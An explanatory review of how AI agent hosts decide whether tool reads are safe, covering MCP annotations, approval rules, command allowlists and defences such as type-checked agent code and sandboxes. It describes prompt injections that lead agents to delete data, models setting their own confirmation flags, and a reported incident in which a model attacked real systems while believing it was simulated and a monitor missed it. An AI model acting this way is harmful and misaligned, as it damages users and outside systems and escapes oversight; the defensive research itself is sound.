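| Promised functions that don't exist | Count as a fault | Ignored |
| Threshold | Any mismatch in function or any undisclosed effect | Match below 80% |
| Result | 1,907 of 17,030 (11.2%) | 1,393 of 10,240 (13.6%) |

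The two percentages are close by coincidence. Suppose a server has 20 features and its README omits only one, which deletes customer records. The README covers 95% of the features, so MCPDiFF puts the server in the "mostly match" group. A server with two features that leaves a harmless one out of its README scores 50% and counts as a substantial mismatch. Counting servers with at least one inconsistent tool would give DCIChecker a figure of 35%. That still wouldn't be comparable with MCPDiFF's figure, because one inconsistent tool often isn't enough for MCPDiFF to class a server as a substantial mismatch.

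The choice of text matters most for agents, because a model normally receives the tool descriptions, while the README is for people deciding whether to install the server. A server with a short README and thorough tool descriptions may do badly in MCPDiFF's results without misleading any agent. This might partly explain why only 29% of servers with 1,000 to 9,999 stars on GitHub match their documentation fully, compared with 53% of those with fewer than ten. Popular projects may have more features than a README can list.

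MCPDiFF can still find serious omissions. Li and colleagues describe a server, zerops-mcp, that is documented as providing read-only access to GitHub, but its code contains an undocumented function that changes users' information.

Shi and colleagues rebuilt MCPDiFF from its published description and tested it on their own samples. It found 90 of the 197 inconsistent tools in the real sample, but that comparison favours DCIChecker because DCIChecker had originally flagged 192 of the 197. In a second test, with 40 artificial mismatches of each type, MCPDiFF detected 38 undeclared data leaks and 26 undeclared changes of state, but only two cases of heavy resource use. It therefore detects hidden effects better than its overall score suggests.

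### A lookup that updates a last-access time

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tool that looks up a user's profile. In slightly changed form, its code is:

```
def look_up_profile(user_id):
    row = db.fetch("SELECT name, email FROM users WHERE id = ?", user_id)
    db.execute("UPDATE users SET last_access = now() WHERE id = ?", user_id)
    return row
```

The description mentions only the lookup, so by Shi and colleagues' definition the update is an undeclared effect and the tool is inconsistent. Whether the tool could have a read-only label is a separate question, and MCP's own documents are not entirely clear on it.

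The schema requires that a read-only tool "does not modify its environment" but doesn't define the environment, so a developer might argue that updating a timestamp is bookkeeping and doesn't count. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for the protocol's C# software, is stricter. It allows read-only tools no side effects except the use of computing resources, and specifies that they don't "create, update, or delete data in any system". The lookup breaks this rule because it updates a row, but taken literally, the rule would also exclude any tool that adds a line to an access log.

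The observer test gives a more practical answer, which depends on who uses the last_access field. If nobody does, the update matters no more than a line in a log. But suppose the company deletes accounts that have been inactive for two years, and a user asks an agent to check the email addresses of 500 customers. The agent looks up each profile, and all 500 customers now appear to have been active today. The next clean-up keeps accounts it should have deleted, and the old dates are gone. The agent doesn't see this because the tool returns only names and email addresses.

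The lookup therefore shouldn't be labeled read-only unless the developer can be sure that no person or program relies on the field. But accurate labels would make it look slightly riskier than a tool that deletes the whole profile. The lookup's destructiveHint should be true because the update overwrites the old date, and its idempotentHint should be false because a second call writes a later time. The deletion tool's idempotentHint could be true, because deleting the profile a second time has no further effect. A host that relies on these labels would have to ask the user about every lookup, which gives the developer a reason to label the tool read-only anyway.

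A better solution is to change the code so that last_access records only the customers' own logins, and the agent's lookups go into a separate log that the clean-up doesn't use. The read-only label would then be reasonable for everyone except the administrator who reads that log. If the update has to stay, the developer should state it in the description, for example "Returns a profile and sets its last-access date to now". The tool still wouldn't be read-only, but its description would match its code, and the model might detect the problem before looking up 500 customers.

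## How agents and their hosts decide that a call is safe

The host must run each tool call, block it or ask the user. It rarely has the tool's code to examine, so it decides from the tool's label, its name, the text of the command or a language model's assessment. A read with a side effect can pass all of these checks.

### Labels and verbs

A host that relies on annotations doesn't ask the user for approval when the server has labelled a tool as safe. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the default behaviour of 41 open-source hosts and agent SDKs (kits for building agents) in their source code. VS Code asks before ordinary MCP calls but not before calls to tools labelled read-only. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, doesn't ask if a tool is labelled non-destructive and either read-only or closed-world (meaning that the tool doesn't reach outside systems).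 A web search labelled read-only and non-destructive therefore runs without approval, even if it is also labelled open-world.

Other rules rely on the verb in a tool's name. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code user can write the rule `mcp__github__get_*` to approve every tool on the GitHub server whose name begins with "get_". The security company PolicyLayer lists a tool called get_my_emails as a low-risk read. The tool's developer supplied no description, so the entry is based on the words "get" and "emails".

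The verb in a call's name is an unreliable guide to whether an email call is safe. The agent platform Notte has a call that lists emails and marks every message it returns as read, because its mark_read setting is true by default. The call uses the GET method, so a rule that allows every GET would also allow it.

Matching words also misses many openly harmful tools. Yao and colleagues wrote a program that looked for destructive verbs, destructive labels, descriptions that warn of permanent effects, and confirmation steps in the code. In 40 projects whose tools they had listed in full, the program flagged only 54 of the 188 destructive tools it had extracted. A host that asked only about flagged tools would not have asked about the other 71%, and most hosts have less information than the program did because they can't search the code.

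### Lists of permitted commands

Coding agents do much of their reading through shell commands, so many hosts keep a list of commands that need no approval. Ma (2025) recommends approving grep, find and pytest in advance, as commands that only read or gather context. But pytest executes a project's code even when it only lists the tests, and find can do much more than find files:

```
find reports -name "*.tmp"                 lists the temporary files
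find reports -name "*.tmp" -delete         deletes them
find reports -name "*.tmp" -exec ./x {} \; runs the program x on each one
```

Claude Code has a built-in list of read-only commands, including ls, cat, grep, find and some forms of git. It also checks the rest of the command, and asks for the user's approval before running find with -delete or -exec. In its normal manual mode, it also asks before running a find command that contains an unquoted asterisk. The shell replaces the asterisk with the names of the files and subfolders in the current folder before find starts. If the folder contains a subfolder called "archive" and a file called "-delete", the shell can turn `find *` into `find archive -delete`, which deletes the subfolder.

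The documentation lists further exceptions. On Windows, Claude Code asks for approval before running any command that names a network path, because just opening such a path can send the user's Windows credentials to the remote machine. It also asks before a command that moves to another folder and runs git there, because git may execute that folder's hooks. It asks before running ps, which lists running programs, in a form that could print those programs' environment variables. It also asks when it can't parse a command or when the command is longer than 10,000 characters.

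This is much safer than a list of names, but somebody had to think of each exception. Users who write their own rules can easily undo the protection. The rule `git * main`, for example, also approves git commands with the `-c` option, which can make git run any program named in the command.

Approvals can also be too broad. The editor Zed lets users approve shell commands by pattern, but they can approve an MCP tool only as a whole. If a user clicks "always" for an agent's harmless query through a general SQL tool, they also approve any deletion the agent later sends through that tool.

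A few hosts restrict reads because of what the agent would learn. Mistral's coding agent, Vibe Code, asks before reading files outside the working folder. It also asks before opening .env files, which often contain passwords, even if the user has permanently approved the file-reading tool. This makes leaks harder, since an agent can't send out a password it hasn't read.

### When nobody asks

Asking the user is the last resort, but Yao and colleagues found that 32 of the 41 hosts (all 16 SDKs and 16 of the 25 applications) have no approval step by default. Of the other nine applications, seven ask before ordinary calls, Codex decides from annotations, and Qwen Code has a language model classify each call.

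The server itself can also ask the user to confirm a call, through an MCP feature called elicitation, but only if the host passes the question on. Few servers do this. From a sample of 1,000 projects in the official MCP registry, Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server. They call a tool destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

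Some server and host developers leave it to the other side to check whether a call is safe. One server for QGIS, a mapping program, skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Another server requests confirmation before dropping a database, but drops it anyway if the host can't relay the request to the user. The hosts Cline and LibreChat neither relay such requests nor make their own, so with either one, the server drops the database without anyone's approval.

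Yao and colleagues paired 269 destructive tools with the 25 applications and calculated how often a call would run with no enforced approval. They then changed the hosts' defaults in the calculation:

| Default | Destructive pairings that run unapproved | Harmless flagged pairings in which the user gets a question |
|---|---|---|
| As the hosts are now | 60.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host passes on the server's questions | 56.7% | 35.2% |
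| Every host asks unless the tool's label is read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 82.6% |

The 60.7% figure depends heavily on the choice of hosts, because each application counts equally regardless of how many people use it. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers it to 47.5%.

The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools with a reassuring label and no confirmation on the server. The report server's open_report would be one of them, since it sends an email but is labelled read-only. Some of these labels may be accurate. Language models made the study's classifications, and two people who checked a sample disagreed with the models on five of 56 tools, always because they considered an action, such as renaming a project, reversible or harmless. But the 5.4% covers only tools that the word-matching program flagged. Including the tools it missed, the share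 is at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. Hosts could catch some of the false labels by skipping the question only for tools labelled read-only, but this would mean even more questions.

The 82.6% figure covers tools that looked destructive to the program but turned out not to be, which are not the same as ordinary lookups. The rule would still trigger questions about many lookups, because about a quarter of the tools in Trofimov and Novikov's census have no annotations. More questions also lead people to click through without reading, as with OpenAI's link warnings. Yao and colleagues measure only whether a person has to decide, not whether that person reads the question.

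Even an attentive user may not have the information to decide whether a read is safe. A prompt that shows "open_report, 17" doesn't show that the call also sends an email to the report's owner.

### Confirmations that the model gives itself

Many servers that want a confirmation accept one from the model. The tool has an argument such as "confirm", and the server refuses to delete anything unless its value is true:

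```
delete_note(title="old draft")                  refused: set confirm=true
delete_note(title="old draft", confirm=true)    deletes the note
```

The model writes both calls, so no person has to be involved. In tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set the confirmation flag in its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested it and without consulting the user. These deletions did no harm because the user had requested them, but the confirmation step provided no protection.

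Yao and colleagues also tested deletions that the user had not requested. The user asked the agent to list some notes and delete one. The listing tool was read-only, but its reply ended with a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025" too. Four of five inexpensive models carried out that deletion in 479 of 960 runs, and the fifth never did. When the server required the flag and the planted text didn't mention it, the models that attempted the deletion still supplied the flag and succeeded in 127 of 169 cases.

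Servers often fall back on such a flag when they can't reach the user. In the sample, 168 tools ask the user by default before acting. If the host can't pass the question on, 100 of them accept a flag from the model instead, 30 proceed anyway, and 38 refuse.

### Exempting reads from checks

Hosts can reduce the number of approval prompts by not checking reads. Claude Code's basic scheme requires approval for shell commands and file edits but not for reading and searching files. Some research systems also leave reads unchecked. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that refuses calls it cannot reverse, but the guard scores only tools that a human author has listed as changing something.

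*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) measured the effect of such an exemption. In Shavit's system, a language model reads the user's request and the list of available tools, then plans the tools, arguments and order the task needs. Ordinary code compares each of the agent's calls with the plan. The model writes the plan before the agent reads any outside content, so planted text can't add anything to it. In one task, a user asks who else is coming to an event, and the event's description contains an instruction to email an attacker. The system blocks the email because the plan includes only calendar and contact lookups.

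Shavit replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants such instructions in simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks. On the 76 test tasks, the full audit cut successful attacks from 45.7% to 3.3%. But it flagged at least one call in 40% of the tasks that contained no attack. In one set of these runs, 44% of the flagged calls only looked up the user's own data.

Shavit therefore sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools by hand, based on their descriptions. He classified 44 as local reads, which retrieve the user's own mail, files, messages or similar data without any outward effect. Another 24 were writes or outward actions. He classified the last, get_webpage, as an external read because the address it requests can carry data out. When local reads bypassed the audit, the share of harmless calls it flagged fell from 25.0% to 13.9%, and attack success "at the harmful step" stayed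 at 2.0%. When get_webpage bypassed the audit too, attack success rose to 5.8%.

The rise to 5.8% is good evidence that external reads need checking. The unchanged 2.0% is much weaker evidence that local reads can go unchecked, because Shavit defines the harmful step as the first malicious call that is not a local read. The result largely follows from that definition, since a local read can never be the harmful step. If the first malicious call of any kind counts as the harmful step, attack success rises from 3.3% to 11.4%. Shavit reports both figures and explains that these attacks still need a later write or outside call, which the audit checks.

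### Whether an injected read is harmless

The exemption is based on the assumption that an injected read does no harm unless the agent then writes or sends something. This is reasonable for theft, since an attacker can't use a stolen email until it leaves the agent, but it doesn't hold for reads that have side effects of their own.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a test inbox in which the tool that lists emails returns up to 25 at a time and marks them all as read. If a stranger's message told the agent to look through the whole inbox before answering, four calls would mark 100 messages as read, including a payment reminder that the stranger wants the user to overlook. The agent would not have to write or send anything, so it would never reach a step that is checked.

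An attacker could exploit other reads from earlier sections in the same way. A planted instruction could make an agent keep receiving a job from a queue until the queue sets the job aside, or use up a one-time token so that an application can't start. It could also make the agent open a decoy file, after which security staff might lock the user's account. These attacks do harm by causing disruption, but fewer attackers may want to use them because they don't yield data or money.

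Shavit's definition excludes reads with an outward effect, so a tool that notifies somebody should not count as local. But the definition is hard to apply from tool descriptions alone, and open_report would count as a local read based on its description. Shavit acknowledges that an attack using only reads, or a wrongly classified tool, would evade the system.

The recorded runs also come from an old model, GPT-4o from May 2024. In a live trial with GPT-5.2, the agent followed the planted instruction in none of 20 runs. If the agent's true rate of following it were one in ten, there would still be about a 12% chance that it never did so in 20 independent runs. The trial suggests that newer agents resist this attack better, but it does not show that they are immune.

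A second language model reviews the calls that the audit flags. It receives the user's request, the plan and the agent's calls, but no tool results, so planted text can reach it only if the agent has copied that text into an argument. With local reads exempt, and so never sent for review, the model cleared 9 of 41 wrongly flagged calls and none of 242 harmful ones, taking about 3.6 seconds per decision.

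### Training agents to know what a call does

If the host doesn't check, the agent's own caution matters more. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built EffectWorld, a simulated office for training small models. Each tool has one of four types:

| Type | What the call does | Example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Calculates a result from its arguments | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Skip it if the answer is already known |
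| Read | Looks at stored data without changing it | Find events | Don't repeat it unless something has changed the data |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move an event | Read the data first |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Delete an event, send an email | Propose it and wait for the user's approval |

An operation's type depends on its consequences. For example, sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipient may have read it.

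Before training, the model Qwen3-4B completed 53% of 498 office tasks and made 94 destructive calls without approval. After training, it completed 99% and broke none of the safety rules. Kovalenko and Redchych then gave it 547 tasks in an online shop whose tools it had never used. The trained models completed 79 to 83% of these, depending on the training data, compared with 74% before training, but unapproved payments, cancellations and refunds rose from 7 to between 24 and 37. The trained models paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 tasks that involved buying something.

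The model had probably learned to be careful with particular tool names, because the training never showed it the types. The researchers tested this by writing the types into the tool descriptions and varying the tools' names in a third of the office examples. Unapproved calls in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, which could be chance. One training method brought them down to 5, but that model completed only 67% of the shop tasks. Three other small models also asked less often in the shop after training. These models have four billion parameters or fewer, and much larger ones may transfer caution better.

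EffectWorld can't show whether a model would notice a read with a side effect, because its reads change nothing. A tool that marks emails as read would have to be classified as a write. But each tool also lists the data it reads and the data it writes, so an email tool could declare that it reads the message and writes the unread marker, which MCP's readOnlyHint can't express.

### Models told that they were in a simulation

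Telling an agent that it is in a simulation implies that every tool there is harmless. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had mistakenly told Claude models this in cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September covers four incidents in which models broke into real systems.

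In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Throughout, its written reasoning described the internet as simulated. When security scanners installed the package, the model treated them as part of the exercise.

Anthropic showed separate copies of the same model each tool result from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion in about 1% of its steps. In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to the model's belief that it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

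Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with changes. Adding realistic details, such as genuine certificate information, made the model more likely to write that the target might be real, but it continued about as often as before. It stopped uploading by the original route only when it was told explicitly in a tool result that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of the replays. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when given immediately before its next step, and in 40% when given three turns earlier.

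Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A checker that relies on the agent's description of its environment can repeat the agent's mistake, and here the network connection was open regardless of what the model wrote. The classifiers that approve or block calls in Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped two of the three incidents that Anthropic examined in depth. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had really been disconnected from the internet.

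## Ways to guarantee that a read has no side effects

A tool's name, its label and a model's assessment of it can all be wrong. Stronger measures make a side effect impossible or stop it as it happens. Some check code before it runs, and others restrict what a running program can access.

### Pure functions and effect systems

A pure function calculates a result from its arguments and does nothing else. For example, a function that counts the letters in a word always returns 5 for "North". Bao and Rompf call a piece of code pure if it finishes, always gives the same result for the same inputs, and has no effect that other code could notice. By this standard, reading a stored value that can change is impure even if the read changes nothing, because the result depends on when the read happens. A function that opens report 17 can't be pure, since Maria may edit the report between two calls.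 At most, we can require the function to read stored data without writing any.

An effect system can check that. In most programming languages, a function's type gives only the kind of value it returns, such as text or a number. Lucassen (1987), in *Types and Effects*, an MIT thesis supervised by David Gifford, added an effect, which describes what the code may do to the computer's memory. It may allocate, read or write, and each of these applies to a region, a named set of memory locations. In simplified notation, two functions of the document server might look like this:

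```
title(n)         returns text    READ reports
open_report(n)   returns text    READ reports, WRITE views
```

An ordinary type system can't distinguish these functions. In an effect system, the programmer declares effects at certain points and the compiler infers the rest. If somebody later changes "title" so that it calls a function that writes to "views", the compiler rejects the program until the declaration matches the code. The compiler also tracks the effects of functions passed as arguments, so a function that applies some operation to every report has whatever effects that operation has.

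Effect systems were originally meant to make programs run faster. Lucassen and Gifford's *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (1988) used effects to find out which parts of a program a parallel computer must run in order. Two pieces of code interfere if one may write to memory that the other reads or writes, so two reads never interfere. Code that only reads is also idempotent, so the compiler can run it once and reuse the result until something writes to the data. Systems that run an agent's reads early rely on the same reasoning, but they depend on someone having labelled the tool correctly, whereas Lucassen's compiler checks the code.

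The compiler assigns effects before the program runs, so it has to include every effect the code might have. For example, if open_report adds a row to "views" only when the reader isn't the report's owner, the compiler still gives the function the write effect for every call, because the reader isn't known yet. It therefore labels some harmless calls as writes, but it never labels a write as a read, which is what a false readOnlyHint does.

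Few programmers use effect systems in everyday work. Bao and Rompf mention Java's checked exceptions, a limited effect system that many programmers consider a failed experiment because it requires so many annotations.

### Functions that can't write

Most programs run with all of their user's permissions, so any function in them can open any file the user can. In a capability system, a function can act only on things to which it holds a reference, and it can't invent references. Scala, a general-purpose programming language, has an experimental feature called capture checking that records these references in types. The example below adapts a small class by tanishiking, in *Introduction to Scala 3's Capture Checking and Separation Checking*:

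```
class Report(start: String) extends caps.Mutable:
  private var text = start
  def read: String = text
  update def replace(s: String): Unit = { text = s }

def count(r: Report): Int  = r.read.length     // accepted
def wipe(r: Report): Unit  = r.replace("")     // rejected
def edit(r: Report^): Unit = r.replace("")     // accepted
```

The word "update" marks a method that changes the report. According to Scala's documentation, a plain type such as Report gives read access, and the same type with a caret gives full access. The compiler therefore rejects "wipe" before anything runs. A caller can tell from the first line of "count" that it won't change the report.

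An example in Scala's documentation is a function that multiplies matrices a and b and stores the result in c. Marking only c with a caret makes a and b read-only. It also forces the caller to supply a separate matrix for the result, because overwriting an input during the calculation would give wrong numbers. These rules belong to an extension called separation checking, which the documentation describes as less mature than capture checking.

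The type of "count" protects only the report. To rule out other effects, such as sending an email, a programmer can require a function of type `Report -> Int`, which cannot hold any capabilities. A function of type `Report => Int`, with a double arrow, can hold any capability.

Effect systems track what code does, while capability systems track what it is able to do. If a function receives write access to report 17 only to pass it to another function, an effect system can treat the first function as harmless because it writes nothing, while a capability system counts it as able to write. However, capability systems need fewer annotations when functions take other functions as arguments. Bao and Rompf compared a basic system of each kind and found that each recognises some pure code that the other misses.

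### Agents that write type-checked code

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies capture checking to agents. Its system, TACIT, is an MCP server to which the agent sends short Scala programs instead of calling tools one at a time. The compiler checks each program in a "safe mode" that forbids features that bypass the type system, and TACIT runs only programs that pass. These programs can reach files, other programs and the network only through TACIT's library.

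A program that needs files asks for one folder and gets access for the length of one block of code:

```
requestFileSystem("/contracts") { fs => ... }
```

The compiler rejects code that keeps "fs" for use after the block, and at run time the library blocks any path outside the folder.

Secrets get extra protection. When a program reads a file from a protected folder, the library returns the text inside a wrapper called Classified. The program can calculate with the text only by passing a pure function to the wrapper's "map" method. In simplified form:

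```
val key = readClassified("secret/key.txt")
key.map(k => k.length)               // accepted
key.map(k => { out.write(k); k })    // rejected: uses the file "out"
```

Odersky and colleagues call this local purity, because only the code that touches the secret has to be pure. The result stays in the wrapper. If the program prints it, the agent gets "Classified(****)" while the user's own screen shows the content. If the work needs a language model, such as summarising a secret contract, the program can pass the wrapped text to a separate model that the user trusts, and the summary comes back wrapped too.

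A sandbox can't easily prevent an agent from leaking private files to a cloud model, because the agent may have good reasons both to read the files and to send text to the model. The leak happens when text from a file ends up in a message, and the sandbox permits each step on its own.

To test the protection, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of secrets. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 planted attacks each, and added 11 requests in which the user asked for the secrets outright or posed as someone entitled to them. Each model did all 131 trials twice, with and without the wrapper:

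| | With the wrapper | Secrets as plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trials without a leak | 131 of 131 | 129 of 131 |
| MiniMax M2.5, trials without a leak | 131 of 131 | 120 of 131 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ordinary tasks completed | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5, ordinary tasks completed | 90.0% | 88.3% |

The design predicts perfect scores, so they mainly show that the implementation has no obvious flaws. The right-hand column shows how much safety otherwise depends on the model. MiniMax revealed secrets in response to 8 of the 11 direct requests. Claude's lower completion rate without the wrapper is partly due to time limits. Claude also sometimes stopped to warn the user about an attack instead of finishing the task.

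The team also ran the AgentDojo benchmark with two other models, and one of 1,926 attacks counted as successful. In that case the agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted a review that recommended another, and AgentDojo scores the attack only by checking for the other hotel's name. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks, against 81.4% reported for CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks data while the agent's program runs. Odersky and colleagues describe the two systems' results as comparable, which is fairer for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the office figures were 50.5% and 53.8%.

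Writing Scala didn't generally make agents worse at their jobs. On τ²-bench, a test of simulated customer service, all three models did slightly better than with ordinary tool calls:

| Model | Airline tasks, tool calls | Airline tasks, Scala | Retail tasks, tool calls | Retail tasks, Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
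| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software repairs, MiniMax solved 125 with Scala and 130 without. The compiler rejected between 0.3% and 7.9% of the customer-service programs, and the agents usually fixed them in one or two attempts. These figures show that models can write the code, but they provide little evidence about separating reads from writes. That is because Odersky and colleagues print one airline method that searches flights and another that cancels a reservation, and the signatures don't show which one changes anything.

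TACIT's file access isn't read-only either. A program that gets access to a folder receives handles with methods for reading, writing and deleting, so an agent that asked for a folder only to read it can also delete its contents. The library's owner could add a second kind of handle without the methods for writing and deleting, much like the plain Report type above.

External commands are a larger gap, since the compiler can't check what they do. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe ones, such as "git diff" and sbt, a build tool for Scala. But "git diff" can run a program named in the project's Git settings, and sbt runs the project's own build code. The sandbox they also advise where security is critical is therefore more important than their examples suggest.

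### Checking a tool's code and confining it

TACIT checks what the agent writes and trusts the tools. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from Brown University, describes a system that instead checks the tools and assumes that the model may be confused or misled.

It works in these steps:

1. The tool's developer runs an analyser that follows the tool's code to every place where it could touch files or the network. The analyser uses no language model.
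2. The analyser produces a synopsis, a short list of possible effects, and the server sends it to the host on connecting.
3. Before each call, the host compares the synopsis with the user's policy. It can refuse the call, allow it, or allow it within limits.
4. If there are limits, the host sends them along with the call. Small sandboxes inside the tool, one around each risky operation, then check the actual file path or web address.

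The sandboxes are necessary because the analyser can detect that a tool writes to a file but not which file the agent will name. Since the developer adds the sandboxes by hand, the analyser also checks that no effect bypasses a sandbox and that no code alters the limits before they reach it.

Adam and colleagues tried this on an existing server for coding agents, after adding hidden usage statistics to its file-writing tool. The synopsis exposed them in its last line:

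```
input(path)    -> effect(fs:write)
input(content) -> effect(fs:write)
input(content) -> effect(net:write)
```

They then replayed two versions of each of three recorded coding sessions, one that followed the user's wishes and one that went wrong. In one of the versions that went wrong, the agent published a project that contained a secret key.

| Protection | Wanted versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
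|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The single sandbox had one fixed set of rules, so it blocked a change to a settings file that the user had asked for and allowed the statistics to be sent out. The combined system could adjust its rules for each call.

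Six recordings are only enough to illustrate the idea. The researchers also supplied the right policy for each prompt, which leaves open whether a user or a model could write such policies reliably. Most of the work falls to tool developers, who have to edit their code, and the prototype handles only tools written in Rust. Many MCP servers use Python or JavaScript, where the same analysis would raise more false alarms. Adam and colleagues report no timings.

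The analyser would detect the email if open_report sends it directly. If the tool only adds a row to a database table, and another program emails everyone listed there, the analyser would detect only the database call. It then has to assume that the call could have side effects, so the host may also refuse harmless lookups.

### What happens when a declaration is wrong

If nobody can analyse a tool's code, someone has to declare what the tool does. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when such declarations are wrong. The system it describes groups an agent's calls and holds back irreversible effects until the whole group is ready. If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then emails a confirmation, Atomix makes the bookings at once but holds the email. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the hotel and discards the email.

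To do this, it needs a short adapter for each tool, about 17 lines long. The adapter names the data that a call touches (its scope), says whether the effect is reversible, and may give a way to undo it. The researchers put one kind of mistake at a time into these adapters and ran 200 trials of each:

| Declaration | Conflicting changes | Irreversible effects that got out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 |
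| Scope too broad | 0 | 0 |
| Scope too narrow | 66 | 0 |
| Wrong effect class | 0 | 17 |
| No way to undo | 0 | 35 |

Claiming too much was safe, but it can make other agents wait longer than they need to, as when an adapter claims all reports for a call that touches only report 17. Claiming too little let errors through. The rate of 17 in 200 doesn't generalize, because a wrong class does harm only when Atomix has to call something off. In another test, Atomix should have withheld all 500 emails. It released 300 when email was misclassified and none when the class was correct.

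Nobody in these tests declared a write as a read, but that would be the same kind of mistake. If the adapter classifies open_report as an ordinary read, the owner gets the email immediately. The correct class is irreversible, so Atomix holds the call and returns only a notice that it is queued. Holding the call works well for writes such as a confirmation email, whose result the agent doesn't need. But an agent that asks for report 17 needs the text to decide what to do next, and Atomix can't fetch the text without triggering the email.

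### Restrictions outside the program

The oldest measures limit what a program can access, without examining its code. They work on any program in any language, even if its author lied about what it does.

A service rejects changes made through a read-only account or access token, such as a database role with only SELECT rights. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token that allowed the deletion. If the token had been read-only, the hosting provider would have rejected the command, whatever the agent had concluded. But this protection only blocks actions that the service classifies as changes. If a site classifies viewing a profile as a read, a read-only account can still view the profile and trigger a notice to its owner.

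On a read-only file system, the operating system rejects every write and stops updating access times. Many programs fail under these conditions because they need somewhere to put temporary files, so a host can give them a separate folder and delete it afterwards. The Brown prototype similarly keeps all of a shell command's file changes in a temporary layer and checks them against the policy when the command ends.

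Blocking outbound traffic stops leaks through web addresses, tracking pixels, hidden statistics and emails, but it also stops the agent from looking anything up online. The usual compromise is to allow only a list of permitted sites. Adam and colleagues point out that such a list can't allow reading a post on a social network while blocking publishing one on the same site.

These restrictions work best together. For the stranger's plugin from the section on software projects, the host could make the project's folder read-only, supply a temporary folder, remove passwords and keys, and block network access. The block must also cover connections to other programs on the same computer. Otherwise, the plugin's test file could still delete reports from the local document server when pytest lists the tests.

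The table compares the measures. "Blocks the read" means that a measure prevents the side effect only by preventing the read as well.

| Mechanism | Type-checked agent code | Code analysis with sandboxes | Read-only account | Read-only file system | No outbound traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link that deletes on GET | Blocks the read | Blocks the read | Yes | No | Blocks the read |
| Private data in a web address | Yes, for classified data | Yes, if the policy covers the data | No | No | Blocks the read |
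| Tracking pixel in an email already received | Yes, without network access | Yes, without network access | No | No | Yes |
| One-time link or queued job | Blocks the read | Blocks the read | No | No | Blocks the read |
| Profile-view notice or a service's audit log | Blocks the read | Blocks the read | No | No | Blocks the read |
| File access time | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Query that calls a function that writes | Blocks the read | Blocks the read | Usually | No | Blocks the read |
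| Query that delays or overloads others | Blocks the read | Blocks the read | No | No | Blocks the read |
| Project code, or a dry run that ignores its flag | Not in external commands | File and network effects | Changes to that service | Changes to files | Changes and leaks elsewhere |
| Tool falsely labelled read-only | Not if its wrapper is wrong too | Yes, if the analyser has the code | Changes to that service | Changes to files | Changes and leaks elsewhere |

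These measures work well against programs that do more than they should, but they work poorly when the read and the side effect are the same operation, as with a one-time link. The service's operators can separate the two, for example with Vault's lookup operation or a button on a sign-in page, but the agent or its operator can only decide whether to read at all.

### Wrappers, remote servers and load

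Every system that checks code relies on some code that it doesn't check. TACIT's library authors can mark a component as safe by hand, and the compiler accepts the mark without proof. This is reasonable for a function that stores its earlier answers, since callers can't tell the difference. The function that sends text to the trusted model has a pure type, although it contacts another program. That type is correct only if the model keeps nothing between requests, which its operator has to ensure. A developer could also present open_report as a function that only returns text, and every program that used it would then pass the compiler's checks and email the owner. EffectWorld's lists of what each tool reads and writes, and MCP annotations, also depend on their authors to be accurate.

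A guarantee is even harder to get for remote servers, because the user can't check which code they run. Adam and colleagues propose remote attestation, in which special hardware in the server certifies that the server has loaded the code the analyser checked. This works only if the operator takes part, which companies that keep their code secret have little reason to do. For their servers, the user can only use restricted accounts and control what the agent sends.

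The types don't show load. A lookup that takes a millisecond and a query that holds up the whole company for nine minutes both have the effect `READ reports`, so slow queries still need time limits or a separate copy of the database. Odersky and colleagues also exclude timing from their guarantee. A pure function could run for a long time if a secret begins with "A" and stop at once otherwise, and an agent could learn which is true by measuring the delay.

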